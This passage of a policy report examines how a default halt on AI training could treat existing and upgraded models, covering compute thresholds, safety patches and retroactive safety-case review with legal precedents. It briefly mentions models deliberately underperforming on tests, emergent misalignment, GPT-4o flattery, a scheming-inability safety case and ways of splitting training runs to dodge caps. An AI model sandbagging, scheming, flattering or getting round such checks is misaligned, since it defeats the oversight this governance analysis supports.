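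Other upgrades leave the weights unchanged. The developer can write better instructions, connect the model to a search engine, let it run code, or add software that divides a long job among many copies of the model. It can also use more computation on inference, by letting the model reason for longer or by generating many answers and picking the best. None of this is training, so a training-based rule would not cover it. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, for example, defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters, and it leaves prompting out of the methods it restricts.

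Changes of this second kind can matter legally as well as technically. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the system's developer rather than the underlying model because it found that components around the model had drawn out the behaviour.

### How large the gains are

In early 2025, many people still thought of fine-tuning as a minor adjustment. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimated that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses compute equal to 14.4% of the original training compute. They noted that the effect can be much larger on narrow tasks.

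That year, the Chinese company DeepSeek took the base version of its existing model V3 and trained it further with reinforcement learning, without first showing it worked examples. The model's accuracy on problems from a difficult American high-school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. DeepSeek later reported that the run took about 101,000 chip-hours, under 4% of the 2.8 million used to train V3. When the company had the new model answer each problem many times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose to about 87% without further training.

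Mathematics suits this method because a program can check the answers, and the gains elsewhere were smaller. Those smaller gains should not much reassure a regulator worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because a large gain in one dangerous skill is enough to undermine the case for an exemption. A program can also check whether a cyberattack worked, as it can with answers in mathematics.

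Post-training has also taken a growing share of computing power. In July 2025, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training, which would make post-training roughly half of the total. Companies seldom publish the breakdown, so it is hard to know how typical this is, but Grok 4 shows that a developer can double the computing power used to train a model without starting a new one.

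Upgrades that don't change the weights can matter just as much. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) studied techniques such as tool use, prompting and choosing among several answers, and found that most of them improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on each answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training computation. On that estimate, Model D, the open-weight model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP, could sometimes perform like a model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP, five times as much as Model A. The researchers caution that this works only within limits and that their figures come from experiments designed for other purposes. Such answers are also too expensive for ordinary customers,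 but an attacker who needs only a few could afford them, as could a company using the model for its own AI research.

### The EU's one-third line

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set two rules for when an upgraded model counts as a new model, depending on who makes the upgrade.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with its own legal duties, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such an effect when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. It chose a fraction over a fixed number because training on the same extra data takes more compute in a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet this threshold.

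For D, a third of the original compute is about 1.7×10^24 FLOP. This threshold is imprecise because the Commission accepts compute estimates within 30% of the true figure. If the outside company doesn't know D's training compute and cannot estimate it, the company must instead use a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. That is 3.3×10^22 FLOP, about a fiftieth of the threshold for a company that knows D's training compute.

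The new provider's duties normally cover only the modification. They are broader if the original model is classified as having systemic risk under EU law, which presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Someone who modified A past the one-third threshold would have to notify the Commission and assess the risks of the resulting model.

The European Commission treats the original developer's own upgrades differently. It considers a model's life to begin at the start of its large pre-training run and to include everything the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release. It adopted this broad reading because developers merge, compress and distil models so freely that it is hard to say where one ends and another begins. The law firm Orrick concludes in *EU Commission* (2025) that the original developer's later training therefore never creates a new model, however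 much compute it uses.

The developer still has duties throughout the model's life. It must keep the technical documentation up to date, apply its copyright policy, and track the model's total training compute. If the model carries systemic risk, the developer must also protect it against theft and keep assessing and reducing the risks, more thoroughly at regular intervals and before important decisions. If upgrades were going to take D past 10^25 FLOP, the developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, and D would be presumed to carry systemic risk.

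So the EU can treat an upgraded model as the same model without removing any of the developer's duties. Under an exemption from a default halt, the same treatment would mean that the developer didn't have to make a safety case. A legislature that copied the EU's reading into such an exemption would let the original developer upgrade A indefinitely. The exemption might even cover the half-finished training run C, because its life on the EU's reading began before the cut-off. The EU's own grace period for older models already works this way, since it covers them throughout their lives, but it ends in August 2027.

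The EU exempts older high-risk systems unless their design changes significantly, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The same test in a default halt could cover new tools and instructions, which a compute test cannot. But a developer would have to guess how a regulator or court would later interpret "significant", and a wrong guess could mean months of unlawful operation.

### MIRI's cap on further training

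Scher and colleagues largely avoid the question of whether an upgraded model is a new model by regulating each training run. Any training of an AI created before the agreement took effect would count as post-training, even if it continued the original pre-training. Each such run would be capped at 10^23 FLOP and would need inspectors' approval above 10^22 FLOP, whoever carried it out.

The cap is 2% of the compute originally used to train D and 0.1% of that used to train A. D is closely comparable to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, which the researchers estimate took about 5×10^24 FLOP to train.

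The limit also has to constrain people whose hardware is too small to be monitored. At full rated speed, a set of 16 H100 chips would take about 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about 73 days to reach 10^23. At 40% of that speed, which is more typical of real training, reaching 10^23 would take six months.

A cap of 10^23 FLOP may still be too high to prevent a large gain. V3 took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, so if computation was proportional to chip-hours, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used about 1.1×10^23. The true figure is probably lower, because reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently than pre-training. The run that greatly improved V3's performance at mathematics could therefore well have been legal under the cap, although the inspectors could have refused it.

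A cap this low would still barely affect ordinary customers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for each token (a fragment of text). A hospital that fine-tuned a model of 120 billion weights on 100 million tokens of its own records would need about 7×10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the cap.

### Modified models in California and New York

California's SB 53 counts compute cumulatively. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. If A's original training used exactly 10^26 operations, its first upgrade would make it a frontier model. D would need another 9.5×10^25 operations, 19 times its original training compute, to reach that threshold.

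New York copied this definition when it rewrote its RAISE Act in March 2026, before the law took effect. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that post-training could now push a model over the threshold even if its pre-training did not.

Both states also require a developer to publish a new transparency report before or when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Neither law defines a substantial modification. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough, and California does the same. This is tolerable when a substantial modification only means having to write a report, but under a default halt, the developer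 would decide when its own exemption ended.

The rewrite also removed New York's rule on distillation. Under the original version, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. An upgraded D could have qualified through distillation from A, however small its own training run. Both states now define frontier models only by compute, and SB 53 never had a distillation rule.

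That omission matters because distillation achieves more with each calculation. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for it reducing the compute needed by up to about tenfold, so 10^24 FLOP of distillation into D might be equivalent to as much as 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training. The EU's counting method also leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. It does include the compute used to generate private training data when a regulator is assessing systemic risk, but this is usually much smaller.

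California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, took a different approach. It would have treated a covered model as new once someone fine-tuned it with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. It also defined "derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies with smaller changes, and copies combined with other software. A default-halt law could use a similar category to keep small modifications within the exemption but attach conditions to them, including conditions on new tools.

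### The same model under each test

The tests set very different limits for D. The table shows how much extra training each test allows and how long that training would take on 16 H100 chips at full speed.

| Test | Extra training allowed (FLOP) | Share of D's original training | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, outside company that cannot estimate D's compute | 3.3×10^22 | 0.7% | 24 days |
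| Scher and colleagues, each run | 10^23 | 2% | 73 days |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, level at which fine-tuning should count | 7.5×10^23 | 15% | 1.5 years |
| EU, outside company that knows D's compute | 1.7×10^24 | 33% | 3.3 years |
| EU, original developer | No limit; systemic-risk duties presumed after 5×10^24 | 100% at that point | 10 years |
| California and New York | 9.5×10^25 | 1,900% | 190 years |

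The highest line is almost 3,000 times the lowest, mainly because the consequences of crossing them differ so much. A developer that crosses California's line has to publish documents, while training that crosses the MIRI agreement's line is illegal. A default halt is closer to the MIRI agreement, and it aims to stop the kind of improvement that DeepSeek achieved with under 4% of the original compute. A one-third line would be far too high to catch that. A line of 1% or 2% would be more suitable, provided that crossing it led to a closer look and not to automatic withdrawal.

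### Many small upgrades

A limit on each run does little to stop a developer who splits training across several runs. Seventeen runs of 10^23 FLOP would give D 1.7×10^24 FLOP of extra training, enough to pass the EU's one-third threshold, while each run stayed within MIRI's cap. A company with 100,000 H100s could complete each run in about 17 minutes at full speed. The agreement's main protection is that inspectors would have to approve all seventeen runs and would presumably notice the pattern.

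The authorities would not see runs below 10^22 FLOP. About 167 such runs would add up to the same total and take more than three years on 16 chips. Ten groups could finish in about four months if each trained its own copy and they then merged the weights, though merging may lose some of the gains. Scher and colleagues define a training run broadly enough that the authorities could perhaps treat a planned series as a single run, but they would first have to find out about it.

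A limit expressed as a fraction also lets compute increases compound if each upgrade resets the baseline. If a developer may add up to a third of the model's current compute each time, four upgrades can bring the total to (4/3)^4, or about 3.2 times the original. The baseline should therefore stay fixed at the version that existed on the cut-off date.

The simplest remedy is for the law to keep a running total of all the training a model has received since the cut-off, and to reset it only when the regulator accepts a safety case. With a total limit of 10^23 FLOP, a developer that gave D two upgrades of 6×10^22 would exceed the limit on the second. The total also has to follow the weights from one company to the next. Otherwise one company could add 20% to a model and pass it to another, which could add 20% more, with neither exceeding a third. For merged models, the law could borrow from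 the EU's rules on cumulative compute, which count the compute used to train all the weights that went into the merger.

A drawback of cumulative counting is that it includes compute used for routine maintenance. A developer that retrained A every month to correct factual errors would eventually reach any limit, even if the model never became more capable. Reaching the limit should therefore prompt a check on what the model can do.

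### Testing what the model can do

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, relies on such checks. A signatory writes a report explaining why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and must update it if something materially undermines that explanation. Examples include further post-training, access to more tools and an increase in inference compute, so the code covers the upgrades that a compute test misses. A signatory that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. It must also normally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

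The code also sets lighter requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, such as one whose risks the developer has already assessed in full and found acceptable. To qualify, a new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and have no other known feature likely to increase the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. If the model qualifies, the developer is relieved, for example, of the usual requirement for outside evaluators.

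This is close to the identity test that an exemption needs. An upgraded A would remain exempt if it were at least about as safe as A was on the cut-off date. But an exempt model may have no safety report to compare against. The law could solve this by requiring developers to record a baseline when they register the model: its results on tests of dangerous skills, the tools it can use, and how much computation it may use on each answer. This is much less work than a safety case because the developer only has to describe the model, not show that it is safe.

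Tests of ability can understate what a model can do if the testers give it poor instructions or it deliberately underperforms. They also miss what nobody thought to look for. OpenAI's standard evaluations and small user trials of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o had looked good, but it had no deployment test specifically for flattery.

Statistical tests can also miss small gains. Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model answers about half of them correctly. If each version is given a new set of questions, two versions have to differ by about 10 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Five successive upgrades could each add 4 points without any of them showing a significant gain, even though the total gain is 20 points. Comparing every version with the one from the cut-off date would reveal the change, just as a fixed baseline does for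 compute.

The most serious limitation is timing, because testers can only examine a model that already exists. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer limits based on capability but use compute because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. If the default halt is meant to stop dangerous training, a test afterwards is too late, because the developer already has the more capable model and its staff can use it.

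Compute is a poor guide to behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by asserting that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions the researchers had selected, while the original model gave almost none. A fine-tuning run that small would pass every compute test in the table.

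A default-halt law would therefore do best to use both a running total of compute and a comparison of abilities and behaviour. From the running total, a developer can know in advance when it needs permission to train, and inspectors can check the figure against records of chip use. The comparison can then be used to decide whether the result may go into use as the old model rather than a new one. For new tools and extra inference, which involve no training, only the comparison works. Repeating it every time someone edited an instruction would be impractical, so the law could require it when the developer went beyond the tools or inference budget in its registered baseline.

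### Safety patches

Suppose testers discover that a certain phrasing gets model A to explain how to make a nerve agent. The developer could probably retrain the model within days to refuse. But if any retraining ended the exemption, the developer would have a reason to leave the fault in place. This is a strong argument for exempting safety patches.

A developer can often patch a model by adding a filter outside it that blocks dangerous requests. This doesn't change the weights or add any ability, so the law should let developers add filters freely. But it should treat removing or weakening a filter as a change to the model's safety, even though no training is involved.

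Patches to the weights are harder to classify, because developers use the same techniques to make a model safer and to make it more useful. Fine-tuning on human preferences can teach a model both to refuse bad requests and to follow good ones more skilfully. A developer could also include a lot of programming practice in a training run and call the whole run a safety update. The New York and California laws avoid this problem by counting the compute used for all material modifications towards the threshold, with no exception for safety work.

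The purpose a developer gives for a patch is therefore weak evidence compared with the patch's effects. A genuine patch should reduce the fault it targets without raising the model's scores on dangerous skills. Testers need to measure those skills without refusals, for example by applying the same training data to a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Otherwise, the scores could fall even though the patch made the model better at answering dangerous questions, because it also taught the model to decline them. Testers should also check behaviour unrelated to the patch, since the insecure-code experiment showed how far the effects of narrow training can spread.

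Regulators of medical devices have dealt with a similar problem. The US Food and Drug Administration generally doesn't need to review a change that a manufacturer makes solely to strengthen a device's cybersecurity. For devices that use AI, a manufacturer can also submit a plan describing future modifications and how it will test them. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The MIRI agreement has a smaller version of this idea, in which its technical body would approve in advance a set of small changes that a developer could make during a monitored training run.

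An AI regulator could approve a patching plan for model A when the developer registered it. The plan would specify the kinds of training data, a compute limit and the tests each patch had to pass. If a fault was urgent, the developer could apply the patch immediately and send the regulator the test results within, say, three days. The developer would have to store the previous version securely, so the regulator could compare the two and order the developer to reverse a patch that turned out to be an upgrade.

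## Requiring safety cases for models already in service

A law can require developers of existing models to produce safety cases by a set date instead of exempting those models. This is known as retroactive review. A temporary exemption would eventually impose the same requirement, since the developer of Model A, the hosted model, would need an accepted safety case once the exemption expired.

Governments have taken very different amounts of time to review products and facilities already in use. Britain reviewed all its offshore oil and gas installations in two and a half years. The United States began re-examining its older medicines in the 1960s and still has not finished.

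### Choices the law has to make

No regulator can review every model at once, so the law must set the order of review as well as a deadline. It can set one deadline for the developer to submit its safety case and a later one for the regulator to decide.

Between those two dates, the model either keeps running or goes offline. Suspending it is closer to the spirit of a default halt, but the developer is then harmed by the regulator's delays. If the model keeps running, a developer with a weak case benefits from every month of delay. The effects of suspension also differ between models. Hospitals may depend on Model A, whereas only the developer's own staff use Model B. Suspending Model B would mostly slow the developer's research, which is one purpose of a halt.

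The law must specify whether old models have to meet the same standard as new ones. The maximum acceptable risk should be the same, since equally capable models can do equal damage, but the evidence required can differ. For a model already in service, usage data might fill gaps in old training records.

If a model's safety case fails, the regulator need not take the model offline for everyone. It could accept a case for a narrower use, such as serving only customers whose identity the developer has checked, or give the developer three months to fix a specific fault. It would also need the power to suspend a model immediately in an emergency, as the US government did with two Claude models in June 2026.

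### What changes once a model is in use

The developer of a model already in service can check how people have used it, while the developer of a new model has to predict this. The logs show which attacks people tried and how often the filters stopped them, and the incident records show how long staff took to notice and fix each fault.

Even very large random samples can miss rare failures, though. If reviewers read a million randomly chosen conversations and find no serious help with a weapon, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in a million. If A handles a billion conversations a month, up to about 3,000 of them could still contain such help. Reviewers therefore also need to search for suspicious conversations directly.

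Other evidence gets weaker with age. Two-year-old tests of A's filters used the attacks people knew at the time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) points out that safeguards can become less effective after release as the pool of adversaries grows. New tools can also make an old test irrelevant.

If a hundred hospitals use A, one fault can affect all of them on the same day, and switching A off becomes dangerous in itself. A safety case written when A had few customers would understate both risks.

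A safety case for an existing model is also unavoidably written after development, a weakness that no amount of usage data can fully repair. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI researchers for treating a safety case as something to write at that stage, when the developer has tested a finished system and found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and not merely because test planes did not crash. The developer of an existing model can document the decisions it made but can't go back and make safer ones, so the case must rely more on testing and on controls around the model that the developer can still change.

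Google DeepMind has published a safety case connected with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that was already in use. It argues that the model lacks the abilities needed for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), it was unclear whether the company had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or meant it only as research. The reviewers also found that the case's main claim was very broad, although the case seemed to cover only severe harm from misalignment and not misuse. Under a retroactive review, a developer would have to be clear about a case's purpose and scope, because the regulator would need to know which risks it covered and whether other cases covered the rest.

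### Keeping a safety case up to date

In older safety-critical industries, a safety case covers a system from early development until decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to adopt this practice. They also warn against "paper safety", in which a case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes how a safety case could work for a hosted model. The developer sets a maximum level of risk and does not deploy the model if its estimated risk is higher. After release, a team of testers keeps looking for weaknesses in the safeguards and watches black markets and social media for new methods of getting around them. The developer uses their findings to update its estimate. It must act before the estimate passes the maximum, usually by repairing the safeguards and in an extreme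 case by restricting access. This approach is useful for retroactive review because the same maximum applies on the first day of service and two years later.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a reusable pattern that uses incident trends and other safety indicators to keep a safety case valid through updates and new tools. A current case also helps staff in an emergency. In an example from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), someone posts on social media a way around a model's safeguards, and the response team consults the safety case to decide whether the remaining safeguards are enough.

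Google DeepMind's safety framework allows for updating safety cases if monitoring after release shows a need, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the framework gives little detail on what would count as one. The assessment scored the company 23% on monitoring whether its safeguards keep working. A law could specify the triggers. It could, for example, require the developer to update the relevant part of the case within a month of a successful public attack, the addition of a new tool or a doubling in the number of users.

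All of this assumes that a model stays the same between updates. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that a test result holds until the next update, after which testers can repeat the test. If a model learned continuously from its users, there would be no fixed version for a test result to cover. Its developer would have to argue that nothing the model could learn would make it unsafe, or limit what it could learn.

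### Britain's offshore installations

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen reported in November 1990 and recommended safety cases for every offshore installation, including those already operating. The UK government then made *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, most of which came into force on 31 May 1993.

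Owners of existing installations had until 30 November 1993 to submit their safety cases. They could keep operating for two more years while the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assessed the cases. From 30 November 1995, operating without an accepted case was an offence.

Knott (1993) reported in *Experiences of U.K. safety changes* that fewer than a quarter of owners had submitted a case ten weeks before the first deadline. Almost all owners still met it. The regulator's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) counts 216 cases, all on time, while Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. PRESSING CAMPAIGN TO IMPROVE OFFSHORE SAFETY* mentions one that arrived from Norway a day late.

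HSE then fell behind. It had planned to finish assessing 118 cases by 31 March 1995 but had finished 92 and accepted 89. *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) gives the final total as 225 accepted cases by the November deadline. HSE must have accepted 136 cases in the last eight months, about 17 a month, up from fewer than six a month in the previous 16 months. Some of those cases were probably nearly finished in March. Still, an AI regulator with a fixed decision date should expect the same pressure to approve cases quickly at the end.

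HSE refused none of the cases, but its review led some owners to make changes. By March 1995, assessors had sent owners 588 formal notes about problems that had to be resolved, or might have to be, before acceptance. In a sample HSE analysed, about 10% of its notes led to a physical change or a significant change in management, and the rest led to clarification or more information. The resulting work included replacing six mooring lines on one floating platform and adding fire protection to the lifeboat routes on a drilling rig. Individual changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million. One rig owner could not show that the risks were tolerable and would not commit to upgrades, so it withdrew its case and stopped offering the rig in Britain.

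HSE also compared the risk before and after the planned work on 13 installations. The expected number of deaths fell from about four a year to 1.2, a reduction of around 70%. These are the companies' own calculations, and they include improvements the owners might have made anyway. The industry spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion to comply by the end of 1995, or about £5 million to £6 million per installation.

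Many owners had not finished their improvements when HSE accepted their cases. Baily, who worked for HSE, explains that there was not enough time, so HSE accepted promises of further work and sent inspectors to check on that work. He also worried that companies would treat acceptance as the end of the project. Consultants had written much of the material and then left, and offshore workers found the documents hard to relate to their daily jobs. The regulations partly dealt with this by making it an offence to depart from an accepted case. A similar offence would matter for AI, because a developer could otherwise win approval with strict monitoring and later cut the monitoring staff.

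### Medicines from before 1962

Before 1962, American drug companies had to show that a new medicine was safe but not that it worked. Congress then required evidence of effectiveness as well, including for drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved since 1938. The agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to do an initial evaluation of more than 3,400 of these drugs, which together had over 16,000 claimed uses.

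By 1984, the FDA had found about 2,225 of the drugs effective for at least one use, according to the agency's answers to Congress in Karst (2016), *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. A commonly cited tally says it had found 1,051 ineffective by then, with 167 undecided. Nearly a third of the medicines failed even though doctors had prescribed them for decades, so long use had been poor evidence that they worked.

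The review was less successful at getting drugs that failed off the market quickly. A drug may stay on sale while its proceeding is open. The FDA also estimates that every drug it had approved had five identical or similar products, which could also stay on sale. After a 1984 congressional hearing, the agency listed an estimated 1,800 prescription products that companies were selling without approval while the review continued, according to Citeline's *FDA's LIST OF DRUGS MARKETED WITHOUT APPROVED NDAs*.

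A health association had already sued the FDA over the delays. A federal court ruled against the agency in *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972) and later put it on a timetable. In 1973, the US Supreme Court let the FDA refuse a hearing to a manufacturer that had no adequate trials to present. But the agency still had to rule on each hearing request, and some went unanswered for decades. In early 2016, just under 250 product codes still contained ingredients under review, about 200 of them for unapproved products.

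FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a 27 May 2026 final decision on hormone tablets whose case file dates from 1976. Five proceedings remain open, 64 years after the law changed.

The drug review was much larger than the offshore one, which explains part of the difference. It also covered products that had failed, not just those that needed repairs, and companies had strong reason to contest a finding that would end their sales. But the offshore owners faced a date after which they could not operate without an accepted safety case, and the drug companies had no such deadline. Drug manufacturers formally bore the burden of proof, yet they could keep selling a product while its case was undecided, just as if it had been approved. A law that let AI models run while their cases were pending would need a final date like Britain's to avoid the same result.

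### The nuclear backfit rule

American nuclear regulation gives the owners of existing plants more protection. Under the backfit rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can normally impose a new requirement on a licensed plant only if it shows that the change would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. It does not have to weigh the cost if the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public or to bring a plant back into compliance with its licence.

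The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted a weak version of the rule in 1970, and the NRC adopted a stricter one in 1985. A court struck down the stricter version in 1987 because it could have allowed costs to influence what counted as adequate protection. The NRC corrected that fault and reissued the rule in 1988.

The NRC's response to the 2011 Fukushima disaster illustrates both parts of the rule. A year after the accident, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of power, treating this as necessary for adequate protection. Owners had until the end of 2016 to comply and kept their reactors running in the meantime. The NRC's staff also proposed filters for the emergency vents of 31 reactors of an older design, to catch radioactive material in an accident. They estimated the cost at roughly $15 million a reactor and conceded that the quantifiable benefits were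 worth less than that. In 2013 the commissioners declined to order the filters, and in 2015 they dropped the idea.

Applying the backfit rule to existing AI models would reverse the burden of proof in a default halt, because the regulator would have to justify every demand. But the plants the rule protects already had licences, so their owners had once made a case for them. Models A and B have never been through a comparable review. A default-halt law could sensibly give a model backfit protection after the regulator accepts its safety case. The developer would then know that the regulator could not change the standard every few months without a good reason, but the regulator could still act immediately on evidence of a serious new danger.

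### The review queue

Suppose a regulator must review 80 existing models and has ten teams, each of which takes three months per model. The teams would decide ten cases every three months and finish in two years. If the models keep running during the review, they will run for an average of 13.5 months before a decision.

The order of review matters because some models are much more dangerous than others. The table is based on the assumptions that ten of the 80 models carry either half or 90% of the total risk, and that a model's excess risk ends when the regulator decides to clear it, have it fixed or withdraw it. Exposure is measured in months of the original risk from all 80 models.

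| Order of review | Exposure if ten models carry half the risk | Exposure if ten models carry 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest ten last | 18 months | 22.8 months |
| Random | 13.5 months | 13.5 months |
| Riskiest ten first | 9 months | 4.2 months |
| Riskiest ten first, and offline until decided | 7.5 months | 1.5 months |

Reviewing the riskiest ten models first cuts exposure by a third in the first case and by more than two-thirds in the second, without hiring anyone. Taking those ten offline for three months loses 30 model-months of service. Taking all 80 offline until each is decided would eliminate the exposure but lose 1,080 model-months. A sensible compromise is to suspend the few most dangerous models and let the others run.

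Offshore risk was similarly concentrated. In HSE's sample of 13 installations, three, all of them old, accounted for about three-quarters of the expected deaths before the improvements. The most capable AI models, however, tend to be recent, so a regulator that worked through models from oldest to newest would come close to the worst order in the table.

The regulator has to identify the riskiest models before it has reviewed them. It could rank them roughly using the baseline that developers record at registration, especially if developers also reported the number of users and whether they use the model for AI research. Wrongly placing a risky model near the end of the queue would be a serious error, so teams should be able to move a model up when new evidence appears.

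The number of models may well be higher than 80. Scher and colleagues' estimate of 50 to 100 above 10^24 FLOP dates from mid-2025, and no newer public count at that level is known. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, identified 33 public models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be, but its list also ends in mid-2025. The list counts a base model and its fine-tuned versions as one model, and it cannot include models that companies keep secret, such as B.

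*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) starts from about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Steady exponential growth towards that median would give a little over 60 in December 2026. If the ratio of models above 10^24 FLOP to models above 10^25 FLOP has stayed the same since mid-2025, there would be roughly 100 to 210 models above the lower threshold. This estimate is rough, but it suggests planning for more than 80. Ten teams would need five years to review 200 models.

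Epoch AI concludes that any rule based on training compute must either cope with many models or raise its threshold over time. One way to raise it is to tie it to the frontier. Kumar and Manning expect only about 14 to 16 new models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Ten teams could review that many in six months. Normally, such a threshold would gradually exempt older models that had become no safer, but under a halt the frontier and the threshold would both stop moving.

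Reviewing related models together would also save time. A manager in HSE's survey complained about writing separate cases for installations of identical design. Suppose the 80 models form 40 pairs built on the same base, and the second model in each pair takes one month instead of three. The total would fall from 240 team-months to 160, and the teams would finish in 16 months.

Safety case reviews continue after the first round. In the six months after Britain's 1995 deadline, HSE accepted another 42 submissions and had 31 under assessment, including cases for new installations and revisions to old ones. Ten AI review teams can do 40 full reviews a year, so the regulator would need 20 teams if each of 80 models needed a full review every year. It would do better to save full reviews for major changes and have teams check routine updates in a few days.

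### Retroactive law in the United States

"Retroactive review" is a slightly misleading name legally. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so Congress could not punish a developer for having trained A without permission in 2025. Requiring a safety case to keep serving A in 2028 is different because it regulates what the developer does that year.

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), a law is retroactive if it attaches new legal consequences to events that were complete before it passed, but not merely because it upsets plans people made under the old law. Congress can pass a retroactive civil law if it has a rational purpose, but courts will not assume it meant to unless it says so clearly. A regulator needs express permission from Congress to make retroactive rules. A default-halt law should therefore state plainly that it covers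 models trained before it passed and give the date from which their developers need an accepted safety case.

Congress had exempted a narrow group of old medicines from the effectiveness requirement, and a manufacturer of products containing citrus bioflavonoid claimed the exemption. It had withdrawn its earlier applications for seven of the products and argued that no application therefore covered them. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument in *USV Pharmaceutical Corp. v. Weinberger* (1973). AI developers would probably argue just as hard over the wording of any exemption.

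Charging developers for risks their models created in the past would be harder to defend in court. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law as it applied to a company that had left coal mining in 1965. The law would have required the company to pay an estimated $50 million to $100 million towards retired miners' health care. A fee for reviewing model A in 2028 should survive a challenge based on that case more easily than a charge for the risks the model created in 2025.

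Developers might also claim compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and a regulation can count as a taking if it goes far enough. Courts usually consider how much the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took.

The precedents mostly favour the government. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a man had built a brewery when brewing was legal, and a later ban reduced its value from $10,000 to about $2,500. The court awarded him nothing because the state was preventing harm to the public. In a 1992 case about land, the court added that owners of other kinds of property should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless. A developer whose model failed its review would have a fairly weak claim to compensation, especially after a reasonable notice period.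 The claim would be stronger if the government seized the weights for its own use.

A safety case would contain trade secrets, which raises a separate property question. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the court held that the government might owe compensation for using pesticide data that a company had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but not for data submitted after the law had made clear that such use was possible. An AI law should specify from the start who may see a safety case and what the regulator may publish.

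### Legitimate expectations in the European Union

The result is similar under EU law, though the terms differ. The Court of Justice normally forbids a law from taking effect before its publication, but new rules usually apply immediately to the future effects of an existing situation. A duty to hold an accepted safety case from 2028 onwards would be permitted on this basis, even for a model on the market since 2024.

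The principle of legitimate expectations gives businesses some more protection. A company can rely on a precise assurance from the authorities, though it generally can't expect the law to stay the same. In *Sofrimport* (1990), an importer was shipping apples from Chile when the European Commission stopped issuing import licences. Existing rules required the Commission to take account of goods in transit, so the court awarded the importer damages.

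The AI Act may have created an expectation of this kind by giving providers of older general-purpose models until August 2027 to comply. If the EU adopted a default halt and required safety cases for those models before that date, providers could argue that it had broken a specific promise. The argument might still fail if the danger was serious enough. The EU could avoid the dispute by setting the deadline for safety cases after August 2027.

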